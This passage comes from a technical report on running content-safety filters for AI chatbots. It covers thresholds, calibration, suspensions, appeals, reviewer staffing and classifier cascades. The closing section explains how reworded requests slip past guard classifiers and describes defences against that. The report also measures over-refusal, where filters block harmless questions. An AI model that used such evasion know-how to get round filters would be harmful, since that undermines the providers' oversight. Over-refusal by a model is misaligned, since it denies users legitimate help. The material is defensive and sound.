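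The threshold also depends on the response, because some responses do more harm to innocent users than others. Suppose that a miss does 100 units of harm, leaving a detail out of a harmless answer does 1 and suspending an innocent user does 50. If either response would prevent the harm from a miss, the provider should leave out the detail above a probability of about 1% but suspend the user only above about 33%. One classifier can therefore have a different threshold for each response.

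Self-harm is a difficult case because false positives and false negatives can hurt the same people. Tech Policy Press warns that overly aggressive detection can put vulnerable young people under surveillance when they seek support, while under-detection misses real crises. A low threshold is much easier to justify if a flag adds a helpline number to the answer than if it alerts a parent.

Thresholds may also change after launch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI often launches new models with stricter policies and more computing power for applying them, then adjusts the policies as it learns about real use. Starting strictly makes sense for severe harms, since a provider can loosen a filter later but cannot take back dangerous instructions. Strict thresholds also block more of early users' legitimate requests, so the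 provider should set a date for reviewing the thresholds.

### Calibrating on ordinary traffic

The calculation above needs real probabilities, and a classifier's scores often are not. A classifier is calibrated if about 80% of the exchanges that it scores at 0.8 are harmful. One that learned from equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples will give scores that are far too high for a service where harm is rare. If the training examples otherwise resemble real traffic, the provider can correct the score by using odds:

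odds in traffic = odds from the score × (ratio of harmful to harmless in traffic / same ratio in training)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an exchange is harmful. The training data had equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges, but the example service has 1 harmful exchange for every 9,999 harmless ones. The corrected odds are therefore 9 to 9,999, so an exchange with this score has about a 0.09% chance of being harmful.

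Developers who use another company's classifier may not know how it turns scores into flags. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer asks whether to allow a flagged image that scores below 50%, and whether to be more tolerant in some categories than in others. Another participant wants OpenAI to publish the threshold for each flag because developers otherwise have to guess. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide lets developers choose whether to filter the content, send it for review or act against the account.

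A developer can avoid much of the guesswork by first running the classifier on its own traffic and recording the scores without acting on them. Since almost all traffic is harmless, the share of exchanges above a possible threshold is close to the false positive rate at that threshold. In the example, the filter flags 0.109% of all exchanges when its false positive rate is 0.1%. This estimate is poor for more precise filters. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the filter flags 0.019% of exchanges, and nearly half of those flags are correct, so people have to label a sample of them to estimate the false positive rate.

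Measuring a very low false positive rate also requires a large sample. Anthropic used 5,000 conversations to measure the extra refusals caused by its first Constitutional Classifiers. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, a sample of that size would produce an average of 0.5 false flags. If none of 30,000 harmless exchanges triggers a flag, the provider can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%.

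Recall is harder to measure on ordinary traffic, because even 100,000 random exchanges would contain only about ten harmful ones. Reviewers can learn more by labelling exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 50,000 exchanges a day fall into that band and reviewers find one harmful case in a sample of 1,000. Lowering the threshold to include the band would catch about 50 more harmful exchanges a day, half of those the filter now misses, but would add about 50,000 false flags. That is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 1,000 times as bad as a false flag.

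One case in 1,000 is weak evidence, however, because the true share could be almost zero or more than five times as high. The reviewers should therefore label more of the band before the provider changes the threshold. They also need a separate set of known harmful cases, because some harmful exchanges will score very low and no affordable sample would include them.

The right threshold for one group of users may be wrong for another. Transloadit recommends measuring errors separately for each policy category and user segment instead of quoting one accuracy figure. A provider should also repeat the measurements after it changes the model, the policy or the languages it supports. According to Tech Policy Press, teams that lack performance data for child-safety tools set thresholds incorrectly, assign reviewers to the wrong work and sometimes abandon the tools.

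### OpenAI's classifier for images of child sexual abuse

A better classifier can reduce false flags without missing more abuse. OpenAI estimated that its new image classifier, released on 16 November 2026, achieved this with 48% fewer flags than the existing tool, based on its own evaluation of images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America adds that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to contain abuse. This is consistent with the first result, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags multiplies precision by about 1.9.

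That ratio alone is not enough to work out the precision, which could have risen from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 77%. At 19%, reviewers would still spend most of their time looking at harmless pictures.

Three early partners also tested the classifier, each using a different measure. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material, meaning images that nobody had previously identified. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

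The 72% and the one in four measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A high-confidence flag is more likely to be correct than an average one, and a company may confirm a violation without banning the user. SafetyKit's result is closer to recall, so it doesn't show how many innocent drawings the classifier would flag.

The model card that OpenAI (2026) published with the classifier separates offline from online evaluation. As with text filters, precision falls when harm is rarer than in the test set. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 8% on a service where one upload in 1,000 shows abuse. If hash matching had already removed known images, and these made up half of the abusive uploads, precision on the rest would fall to about 4% even with the same classifier.

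The classifier's lower recall for Black children, which OpenAI itself reported, also makes it harder to choose a threshold. Lowering the threshold for everyone would probably catch more of the images that the classifier now misses, but reviewers would have to check more harmless pictures. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that published metrics help organisations decide where to set thresholds and when to involve a person. Their praise for OpenAI's openness deserves some caution because one of them, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, which builds open safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the launch.

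Organisations that want the classifier must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). This condition is sensible, because a company that could not review flagged images would have to ignore the flags or treat every one as proof. ROOST's free tool, Coop, provides both review and reporting.

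### Choosing a response

A flag can lead to anything from a shorter answer to a report to the authorities.

| Response | When it is most useful | What happens if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block the request or answer | The content would be dangerous whoever received it | The user loses an answer and may not know why |
| Give a partial, safe answer | Some of the information is useful and some is dangerous | An expert gets less detail than the work requires |
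| Ask a question | The request is unclear | The user has to send another message |
| Warn the user | The user may not know the rules or may stop if challenged | An innocent user feels accused |
| Suspend the account | Violations continue after a warning | The user loses access to work, a paid service or support |
| Send the case to a human | The harm would be serious and the evidence is uncertain | A stranger reads a private conversation |
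| Report to an authority | A reviewer has confirmed a crime or an urgent danger | The user may face an investigation |

If the first filter in the example blocked every exchange it flagged, it would block one harmless exchange in 1,000. Many providers could accept that for a severe category. Suspending an account after every flag could lock out nearly 10,000 innocent people a day. Having a person review every flag would require enough staff to handle 10,900 cases a day, compared with 1,355 after the second check.

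A partial answer is often the best response to a dual-use question. For example, an answer about a heart drug can explain how nurses prevent dosing errors and what to do after an overdose without stating the lethal dose. The service still needs to check a partial answer, because the model may include the dangerous detail anyway.

Asking the user for more information is useful when they have no reason to lie. If a parent writes that a child has drunk "the blue cleaner", the chatbot should give emergency advice and ask which product it was. Asking why someone wants to know a lethal dose is less useful because they may lie. If the provider would refuse to give the information to a liar, the chatbot should withhold it whatever the user answers.

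A provider needs a separate rule for reports to authorities. OpenAI says its child safety team reports all instances of child sexual abuse material. The uncertain step is confirming what an image shows, so the provider should set a low threshold for human review and shouldn't treat a classifier's score as confirmation.

Transloadit advises keeping the model's categories, the platform's policy and the enforcement actions separate, so that staff can change each one independently. A provider that finds its suspensions too harsh could then replace them with warnings without retraining the model or changing what counts as a violation.

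### Repeated violations and suspensions

Under the Chinese standard, in CSET's translation, providers must set and announce a rule for taking measures, such as suspending service, against users who enter illegal or unhealthy information many times in a row or "a certain number of times" in one day.

The standard doesn't specify how many flags should trigger a suspension or how long it should last, so each provider has to decide. Suppose the example service has 500,000 users who each send 20 messages a day. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, suspending users after one flag would affect about 9,900 innocent people a day. If the errors were independent, waiting for three flags in a day would reduce this to about one innocent person every two days.

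In practice, a filter tends to make the same mistake repeatedly with the same user. A toxicologist might ask 20 legitimate questions a day, each with a 5% chance of a false flag. Under the three-flag rule, they would have a 7.5% chance of suspension on any day and about a one in three chance over a five-day week. The rule would make the service nearly unusable for some professionals, even if wrongful suspensions were very rare on average.

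The provider can reduce this risk by counting only flags that a second check has confirmed, and by treating several flags about the same task as one. It should also have a person review the conversation before a long suspension.

ChatGPT uses a stricter approach for attempts to find child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* introduces interventions "that interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help". According to Newsroom America, a warning explains the consequences of such behaviour. OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation and pauses the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Further violations can lead to longer restrictions and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

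The Chinese rule applies after repeated violations, whereas OpenAI pauses access along with the warning. Pausing access immediately may stop somebody before the behaviour becomes a habit, but a mistaken flag also takes effect immediately, so the classifier needs high precision.

Such a mistake is especially likely to harm people who have experienced abuse. A survivor may describe the same acts that an offender would, and a warning about the law could discourage the survivor from seeking help again. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, on how AI systems should respond to disclosures of abuse. Keeping specialist support available during the pause also limits the harm.

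OpenAI developed its approach with child-protection organisations and two university researchers who had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. The company could show whether the warnings work on ChatGPT by publishing how many users try again after a pause and how many pauses its reviewers overturn.

### Measuring and reducing over-refusal

Measurements of over-refusal can differ greatly because they use different denominators. On the example service, the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's later classifiers would affect about 5,000 exchanges a day. GPT-6 Astra's 4.7% rate comes from SecureBio's biology test, so it is more relevant to biologists, while Anthropic's figure better describes the effect on users as a whole.

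The false-flag rate is also higher when counted by session instead of by message. If each message has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, a session of 20 messages has about a 2% chance of containing one. An interruption during a long task may ruin the whole session, so a provider should report both rates.

A provider also has to separate the filter's refusals from the model's own. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, did this by testing LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images as well as text, with and without several published filters. They used XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and generated a matching picture for each question. Another language model judged which answers were refusals. The filters substantially increased refusals of these harmless questions.

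Li and Zhan trace the problem to filters that check only the request. Such a filter blocks a harmful request even if the model would have refused it or answered with a warning about the law. It also blocks a harmless request that looks suspicious. Their alternative, OutGuard, is meant to predict whether the model's answer will be harmful.

OutGuard divides its training exchanges into four groups: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, harmful requests that led to a warning or advice, and harmful requests that led to a harmful answer. It treats only the last group as unsafe. Identifying that group is harder than recognising harmful requests, because the model's internal activations already separate harmless requests clearly from the other three groups.

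OutGuard reads the activations for the tokens in the answer and, like Anthropic's probe, learns to give more weight to the tokens that matter:

z = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ

Here hᵢ represents the activations at token i, aᵢ is that token's weight, and z is the weighted sum that the classifier uses for its decision. Additional training terms concentrate the weight on a few tokens and make their activations more distinct from those of the other tokens.

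The researchers train one classifier for each layer of the model and keep those that perform well on a validation set. To select them, they convert each predicted probability p into a danger value that depends on the threshold t:

danger = max(0, (p − t) / (1 − t))

With a threshold of 0.5, a probability of 0.6 gives a danger value of 0.2, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.8. A layer's safety score rises if harmful answers have high danger values and falls if safe answers do. Only layers that score above 0.9 vote on the final verdict. A layer that gets every case right by a narrow margin would therefore be excluded.

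Li and Zhan report that OutGuard detected harmful content about as well as existing filters while greatly reducing over-refusal, including on jailbreaks and on types of data it wasn't trained on. The idea is convincing because harm to the user or to others usually comes from the answer, and it fits the results of Anthropic's exchange classifier.

Like a probe, OutGuard needs access to the model's activations and has to be retrained when the model changes. It may also learn the mistakes of the language model that labelled its training answers. It cannot fix refusals that come from the model itself, since it treats every refusal as safe. A service that streams its answers would need to test how well OutGuard works on unfinished ones, because the training method uses the tokens of the whole answer.

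Providers that stop blocking suspicious requests may still want to record them. Someone who fails 50 times to get instructions for a weapon has received no harmful answer, but the attempts matter for deciding whether to suspend the account. The Chinese suspension rule also counts what users enter, so a provider could not apply it with only a filter that detects harmful answers.

### Appeals

Even with a precise filter, a provider will sometimes punish innocent users, and an appeal may be their only way to correct the mistake. The Chinese standard requires providers to accept complaints through at least one channel, such as telephone, email or an interactive window, and to set rules and time limits for handling them. It does not specifically give suspended users the right to a new decision, so a provider could comply without promising to reconsider a suspension.

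Transloadit recommends an appeal process for consequential decisions and quarantine that staff can reverse. Instead of deleting a suspected file immediately, a provider could hide it while someone reviews it. Child sexual abuse material needs separate legal handling, but for most other content this would prevent a false flag from destroying someone's work.

The time limit for deciding an appeal should fit the penalty. Short suspensions need quick decisions, because a decision after a week comes too late to shorten a 24-hour suspension. The provider should still correct the account's record after the suspension ends, since a mistaken violation could contribute to a longer suspension later.

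To make a useful appeal, the user needs to know which rule the provider applied and, where it is safe to say so, which message or file led to the decision. If the provider removes the conversation, it should keep a restricted copy for the reviewer until the appeal ends, subject to the law on that material. The reviewer should not have made the original decision and should not see the classifier's score before reaching a verdict.

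Successful appeals can help the provider adjust its thresholds, but they are a poor measure of the false positive rate. Many innocent users will leave instead of appealing, and some guilty users will appeal because they have nothing to lose. The provider also cannot find false negatives through appeals, because users have no reason to appeal when the filter fails to stop them. The provider should therefore also review a random sample of unchallenged decisions, including cases in which the filter did nothing.

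## Matching filters and staff to the size of the service

Providers need staff to handle flags, appeals and random checks. Under the Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025, the number of monitoring staff must be appropriate to the scale of the service. According to Latham & Watkins's summary of Article 9 of China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services, providers must deploy content-management measures and staff proportionate to the type, scale and user characteristics of their service.

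### What the Chinese rules leave open

Neither document specifies how many staff are enough. In CSET's translation of the standard, the appendix directs assessors to check that the number of staff fits the scale of the service, interview the staff, and look for records showing that monitoring has improved the model's output. It sets a minimum of 10,000 entries for a keyword library but gives no figure for staff. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full rules on human-like services, contains no staffing ratio in its 32 articles.

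A later technical standard could still set a ratio. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, explain that Chinese regulators often write general requirements and leave the details to technical standards. By February 2026, the committee behind GB/T 45654-2025 had asked for submissions for a standard to accompany the rules on human-like services.

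Chinese rules for online video do contain staffing ratios. According to *“最严”短视频审查新规*, a commentary on short-video rules by the law firm Guantao, earlier documents also asked for review teams that fitted the scale of the service but never defined the phrase. In January 2019, an industry body that Shen (2019) identifies as the China Netcasting Services Association said a platform should have at least one reviewer for every 1,000 new videos it publishes each day. The rule is not legally binding, though the association can publicly criticise or expel members that ignore it.

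In November 2020, China's broadcasting regulator followed with a notice on livestreaming (Zhao, 2020, *Stronger management urged over livestreaming platforms*). The notice requires platforms to have one front-line moderator for every 50 channels and to report their staffing to provincial authorities every quarter (Chen, *China blocks teens, unverified users from spending on livestreaming apps*).

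These ratios are easy to check, but they would work badly for chatbots. The short-video ratio would require 10,000 reviewers for the example service with 10 million exchanges a day, most of whom would have no useful work. A chatbot provider can get a more sensible number by counting the flags that people have to review, and that count depends heavily on the filters.

### What a cascade saves

The average cost per exchange in a cascade is

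cost = c₁ + r × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second checks and r is the share of traffic that the first passes on. Suppose the first check costs a third as much as the second and passes on 10% of traffic. If the second check costs 1 unit, the total is

0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433

The cascade costs about 43% as much as running the second check on all traffic, and the first check accounts for 77% of that cost (0.333 / 0.433). A provider that wants to save more should start with the first check, because halving its cost would cut the total by 38%, while halving the share of traffic passed to the second check would cut it by only 12%. If the first check passed on more than two thirds of traffic, the cascade would cost more than the second check alone.

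These are the approximate proportions of a system that Anthropic built to protect Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues compare the amount of computation it uses with the amounts used by three other designs.

| System | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | Reduction compared with the exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 1.5 times |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | Baseline |
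| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5.4 times |
| Cascade with a probe as the first check | 3.5 | More than 40 times |

Both headline figures use the exchange classifier, the most expensive design in the table, as their baseline. Compared with the previous generation's separate filters, the reductions are about 3.6-fold and 29-fold.

The cascade also accounts for only part of the 5.4-fold reduction. Anthropic built the second check from a newer model and made its software more efficient, and it attributes a threefold reduction to the updated second check alone. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, less than the 2.3 implied by the rounded proportions above. A provider that puts a cheaper check in front of its existing classifier should therefore expect to halve its costs.

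The later saving came mainly from replacing the first check with a probe. The probe uses almost no compute, and it sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second check. The total compute is therefore about 5.5% of what it would take to run the second check on everything, down from 43.3%. This 7.9-fold reduction agrees with the eightfold reduction Anthropic reports. In Anthropic's attack tests, the new system was also at least as hard to defeat.

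Google has tested a different rule for deciding which cases to pass on. The probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) decides cases where its score is very high or very low, and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the uncertainty in the results was large. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. Under this rule, the language model doesn't have to examine obvious violations, but it also can't correct the probe when a very high or very low score is wrong.

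In other cascades, the second model uses most of the compute. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) combines an open filter of 147 million parameters with a second model of 8 billion. If compute is proportional to size, the filter needs about 2% as much as the larger model. On a multilingual test, one setting sent 43% of prompts and 35% of answers to the larger model. Checking prompts would then take about 45% of the compute needed to run the larger model on all of them, and the larger model would use nearly all of that. The provider would therefore save most by sending less to the larger model.

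However, passing on less also reduces quality. At a setting that sent 62% of prompts and 58% of answers to the larger model, the F1 score rose from 77.4 to 81.1 for prompts and from 65.0 to 70.2 for answers. Ordinary traffic probably contains far fewer difficult cases than this test, so a real service might pass on much less. The provider can measure how much by running the small filter on its own traffic for a few days before buying hardware for the large one.

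Probes also add some overhead, because the software that serves the model has to extract the activations without slowing everything else down. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, reports an overhead of 0.82% to 2.26% on a model with 122 billion parameters. The variant with the lowest overhead evaluates each token separately, while the others also keep a running summary of earlier tokens. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that a probe reduced the number of tokens produced per second by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, but that probe ran on an additional graphics processor. If the model occupied eight processors and could not share the ninth with other copies of the model, the extra hardware would matter much more than the lost speed.

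### How many reviewers a service needs

The number of reviewers on duty each day follows from the number of flags, the time each one takes and the hours a person can spend reviewing:

reviewers = flags × minutes per flag / (60 × productive hours)

After its second check, the example service has 1,355 flags a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 113 hours, which requires about 16 people with seven productive hours each. Without the second check, there would be 10,900 flags a day, which would take 908 hours and require about 130 people.

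These numbers are for a single day, and a chatbot has users every day. If each employee works 220 days a year, the service needs about 27 reviewers on its payroll instead of 16, or 215 instead of 130. It also needs people to train and supervise them. The Chinese standard gives monitoring staff other duties, including following national policy and analysing complaints, so a provider that hired only enough people to clear its flags would have too few.

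The difference in cost between the two teams shows how much a provider can afford to spend on the second check. If a reviewer costs $50,000 a year, the larger team costs about $29,500 a day and the smaller one about $3,700. The second check examines 10,900 exchanges a day, so it would save money at any price below about $2.40 per exchange. Hardly any automated check costs that much. The remaining drawback is that the second check also discards some true flags, 45 a day in this example.

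The five-minute review time is an assumption, and probably too short for the hardest cases. A reviewer can recognise a false alarm about a cooking question in seconds, but may need half an hour to read a long conversation with a user who seems suicidal. If 100 of the 1,355 flags took 30 minutes each and the rest still took five, the service would need about 22 people a day instead of 16. Providers should therefore measure review times separately for each category.

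Choosing cases for review more carefully can reduce reviewers' workload. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a small model that estimates when a language model's moderation verdict is likely to be wrong, so that people check only those cases. On a set of texts from OpenAI, with verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it reduced the cases sent to people from 315 to 227 and the expected cost from $122 to $77. A similar 28% reduction would bring the example service down to about 12 reviewers a day. The result comes from a benchmark, though, and a predictor trained on one service's mistakes may not detect another's.

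The example service receives an average of about 56 flags an hour, so it needs about five people working at all times, and more in the evening if that is when people use it most. If the whole team worked office hours, it could review as many flags as arrive each day and still leave a suicide threat unread overnight.

Very small services have too few flags to occupy the staff needed for round-the-clock review. A service with 1% of the example's traffic would have about 14 flags a day, which is little more than an hour's work. But keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five employees with 35 productive hours each. Instead of hiring five people, such a service can put someone on call for the few urgent categories, pay an outside company for night cover, or avoid offering features that need an immediate human response.

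The calculation goes out of date when a service grows rapidly. Singer and Sheehan call the staffing clause in the draft of the 2026 rules common sense, but add that some AI companies failed to follow this principle as their user numbers grew exponentially. If traffic doubles every month and it takes two months to hire and train a reviewer, a team planned for today's traffic will be a quarter of the necessary size when it starts work. A growing provider should plan for the traffic it expects when the new staff are ready, and slow the launch of risky features if the backlog keeps increasing.

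### Options for small, mid-sized and very large services

A small deployer, such as a shop or school that adds a chatbot built on another company's model, rarely needs to build its own filter. It can send text to a hosted moderation interface or run an open guard model. The hosted interface needs no hardware or specialist staff, but its provider receives the users' messages and decides when the filter changes. An open model keeps the messages in-house and lets the deployer choose when to update, but somebody has to maintain it.

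Waibl and colleagues found that the best specialised filters detected 93% to 96% of harmful material, about the same as the best general-purpose models, and that specialised filters were typically about five times faster. A small deployer therefore loses little on ordinary moderation by choosing a specialised filter. Waibl and colleagues also found that cost depended more on how the operator ran a filter than on whether it was specialised or general-purpose.

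The table uses the prices per million input tokens that Waibl and colleagues collected in their June 2026 comparison. It assumes 1,000 tokens and one check per exchange.

| Filter | Price per million tokens | 10,000 exchanges a day | 1 million a day | 10 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation interface | Free | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Llama Guard 4 on a paid host | $0.20 | $2 | $200 | $2,000 |
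| Azure's moderation service | About $3.04 | $30 | $3,040 | $30,400 |

For the smallest service, even the most expensive filter costs less than an hour of a reviewer's time in many countries, so price is a poor reason to go without one. Deployers should choose a filter based on the categories and languages it covers and its accuracy on their own traffic. A free interface is less certain to suit a service with millions of users, because the service would depend on the supplier's usage limits and willingness to keep it free.

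Combining a small filter with a larger model starts to make sense at around a million exchanges a day. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash did this for its marketplace chat, replacing an expensive system that relied entirely on language models. Fast internal models now handle the obvious cases, and a language model scores the more difficult ones on several scales. The system processes millions of messages a day, and DoorDash reports fewer safety incidents. Staff can also test a new rule on past messages before they apply it. A generative AI service could copy this structure, but it would have to check the model's answers as well as users' messages.

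The second model doesn't have to be the most capable one on the market. *GMP* (2026), a test of moderation with overlapping violations and changing rules, concludes that mid-sized models can handle most routine traffic at a much lower cost than the leading models. Its results suggest some caution about harder cases. The open model Gemma 3 27B ranked in the middle or upper part of the field on one of the two tasks with an average F1 score of only 0.58. When the rules are complicated, a mid-sized service should still expect to send some cases to a stronger model or a person.

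A very large provider that runs its own model can use probes on all traffic, an external classifier on the suspicious part and reviewers on what remains. This design takes specialist engineers and needs new probes for every model, but it suits large services because that work is nearly the same for a thousand users as for a hundred million. A company with many users but no access to its model's activations has to use the mid-sized design on a larger scale, unless its supplier offers probes as part of the service.

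| Size of service | Suitable filters | Suitable staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Small: up to about 100,000 exchanges a day | Hosted interface or one open guard model | A named person, with on-call cover for urgent cases |
| Mid-sized: about 1 million | Small filter on everything, larger model on uncertain cases | A small team, with outside help at night and in rare languages |
| Very large: 10 million or more | Probes, then an external classifier | Specialist teams at all hours |

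The boundaries between these groups are rough. A small service may need the same filters as a larger one if it deals with a dangerous subject, and two services of the same size may need very different numbers of reviewers.

### Models that run on the user's device

Some models run entirely on a phone or laptop, so the provider may never receive the conversation. The Chinese standard has separate requirements for these models. Users must activate the service through official channels, and the device must have a security module that checks generated content with keyword lists or similar technology and keeps safety logs. When the device is online, the provider must regularly update the keywords and security settings. The provider must also promptly fix security weaknesses in the model and repeatedly remind users who have gone a long time without installing a major update.

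These rules are weaker than they look. A device that stays offline misses the weekly keyword updates in the standard's reference method, and the on-device rules don't define "regularly". Assessors check that the update and logging mechanisms exist, but the on-device part of the assessment doesn't test how much harmful content the module stops.

The module also has to support either uploading logs when the device is online or exporting them locally. A provider that offers only local export could therefore comply without seeing a log. Its monitoring staff would have complaints to analyse but almost no conversations, however many people used the product. Uploading every log would solve that problem but sacrifice the privacy that leads many people to choose a model on their own device. A reasonable compromise would be to upload counts of flags by category and send the conversation itself only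 if the user agrees.

Keyword lists are probably in the standard because they run on any device, but newer phones and laptops can run better filters. A guard model with 147 million parameters, like the one in *GLiNER Guard*, takes up about 300 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a probe would take up far less. But the device's owner can remove either one, so for the most dangerous subjects the provider should decide what the model can do before releasing it, rather than rely on a filter shipped with it.

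### User numbers and the risk of harm

Risk per user varies so much between services that matching moderation to size alone can result in far too little or far too much of it. Matching by size is fair if each user poses roughly the same risk, because a service with ten times as many users then needs about ten times as many reviewers. It also protects small companies from costs they could not afford, and regulators can verify user numbers more easily than a provider's own estimate of danger.

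A companion app for troubled teenagers might handle only 50,000 exchanges a day, 1/200 of the example service's traffic. If one exchange in 50 showed a serious risk such as self-harm, the app would have 1,000 such exchanges a day, as many as the large service has harmful ones. With equally accurate filters, it would need about ten reviewers to handle the roughly 857 exchanges still flagged each day after the second check. Scaling the large service's 16 reviewers by traffic would give the app only 34 minutes of one person's time a day.

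The cases the app looks for are common, so over 99% of its flags would be correct, compared with 63% on the large service. Its reviewers would spend nearly all their time on people who need help, so a staff shortage would do more damage there than on a service where many flags are false.

The severity of a harm can matter more than its frequency. A biology assistant with 300 users could help one of them make a weapon, which would be no less dangerous because the service was small. Small services can also attract people whom larger providers have banned, particularly if the small services are known to have weak filters.

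The Chinese rules partly account for this. Article 9 lists the type of service and its user characteristics as well as its scale, and the rules require a safety assessment at launch and when a service reaches certain user numbers. Under GB/T 45654-2025, protection should fit the level of risk when a service covers important fields such as medical information, psychological counselling or finance, but the standard's staffing clause refers only to scale. An assessor who read only that clause could approve half an hour of monitoring a day for the companion app.

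Providers can avoid this by basing their minimum protection on the worst harm the service could plausibly do, then adding staff and computing power as traffic grows. For the companion app, the minimum would include someone who can respond to a suicidal user at any hour, even in the first week. For the biology assistant, it would include a strong filter for weapons and checks on who may open an account. A cooking assistant might need neither, even with a million users.

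The provider should also keep the figures behind its staffing decision: flags per day, minutes per review, productive hours, and the longest time an urgent case has waited. The waiting time is the most useful to an assessor, because a team that leaves urgent cases unread for two days is too small, however many users the service has.

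## Why rephrased requests get through, and which defences help

Reviewers mostly see what a filter flags, so if the filter misses a harmful request, the provider may never learn of it. Many of the requests that filters miss are reworded versions of ones they would normally catch. Rewording works for several reasons, which call for different defences.

| Why the filter misses the request | What helps |
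|---|---|
| The filter learned typical wording instead of meaning | Training on paraphrases |
| The request consists of parts that look harmless one at a time | Judging the answer as the model puts the parts together |
| The answer looks harmful only beside the request | An exchange classifier |
| The filter is weaker than the model in a language, dialect or format | Testing and training the filter on that language or format |
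| The user lies about the purpose | Verifying the user, or withholding the dangerous detail from everyone |

A better classifier cannot solve the last problem, because a false claim about the user's purpose can look exactly like a true one. The other four are weaknesses in the filter, and developers have made some progress on all of them.

### Wording instead of meaning

A classifier can do well in training by relying on features that often accompany harmful content, such as certain words or an aggressive tone. A harmful text reworded without those features may then get a very different score, even though its meaning is the same.

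Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how rewording affects the safety scores given by six open filters from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. They had a small language model reword chatbot answers and discard any version whose meaning had changed. In one example, two ways of declining a request got safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41. The lower-scoring refusal contained the word "unsafe", so the filter may have reacted to the word rather than the meaning, as a keyword list would.

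The researchers found that fewer than 1% of the answers a filter had confidently rated safe had at least one rewording that changed its verdict. Among answers confidently rated unsafe, the share was between 36% and 75%, depending on the filter. Rewording was therefore much more likely to get a flagged answer through than to get an accepted one blocked.

The higher figures are uncertain. Several are round numbers, such as 50% and 75%, which suggests that few answers were in the unsafe group. A single bad paraphrase was also enough to count as a change, and the model that checked the paraphrases made some errors.

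To make the filters more consistent, Pinneri and Louizos trained them to give every version of an answer the same score:

Loss = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|

Here pᵢ is the safety score of version i, n is the number of versions, and p̂ is the target score for every version. The target comes from the filter's own scores, so nobody has to label the paraphrases.

Using the average score as the target made the filters worse. Scores drifted upwards, and the filters became consistent partly by rating almost everything safe. The researchers therefore chose a target that depends on how the scores are spread. If a few versions score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. For example, scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.90 have an average of 0.35 but a target of 0.12, because the two high scores do not raise the target. If a few versions score much less safe than the rest, the target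 is the 75th percentile, and in balanced cases it is the 40th.

This training cut the rate of changed verdicts by about 58% on average. The rate fell from 27.9% to 9.1% for the larger Granite filter and from 44.5% to 24.7% for the larger Llama Guard. Accuracy on a separate safety test rose slightly for five of the six filters and barely changed for the other.

The benefit was less clear for styles absent from the training data, such as legal language. Llama Guard changed its verdict on fewer of the answers it had confidently rated unsafe (37.0%, down from 58.3%), but on more of those it had confidently rated safe (10.0%, up from 6.5%). For Granite Guardian, the share of confident safe verdicts that changed rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. A provider that trains on paraphrases should therefore check whether the filter now flags more harmless text in unusual styles.

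### Gaps behind high test scores

A test set contains only the wordings someone thought to include. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for gaps with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of examples. They trained three toxicity classifiers based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. In an ordinary test, the Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic texts and wrongly flagged only 3 of 100 harmless ones.

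These classifiers turn each text into a long list of numbers before they score it. The researchers calculated the lists for 10,000 known toxic texts and fitted a box around them, with a lower and an upper limit in each dimension. The last step of the classifier is a weighted sum, which it converts into a probability, so the lowest score in the box is always at a corner that is easy to find:

z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

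The box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ in dimension i, and wᵢ and b are the classifier's weights and constant. If the score at this corner is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box, including points for texts that nobody has tested.

Suppose a classifier uses only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. In the toxic texts, the first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4, so the ranges form a box. At its centre, (2, 2), the weighted sum is 2, which means an 88% probability of toxicity. At the lowest-scoring corner, (1, 4), the sum is −2, which means 12%. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier would flag a text at the centre but miss one at that corner.

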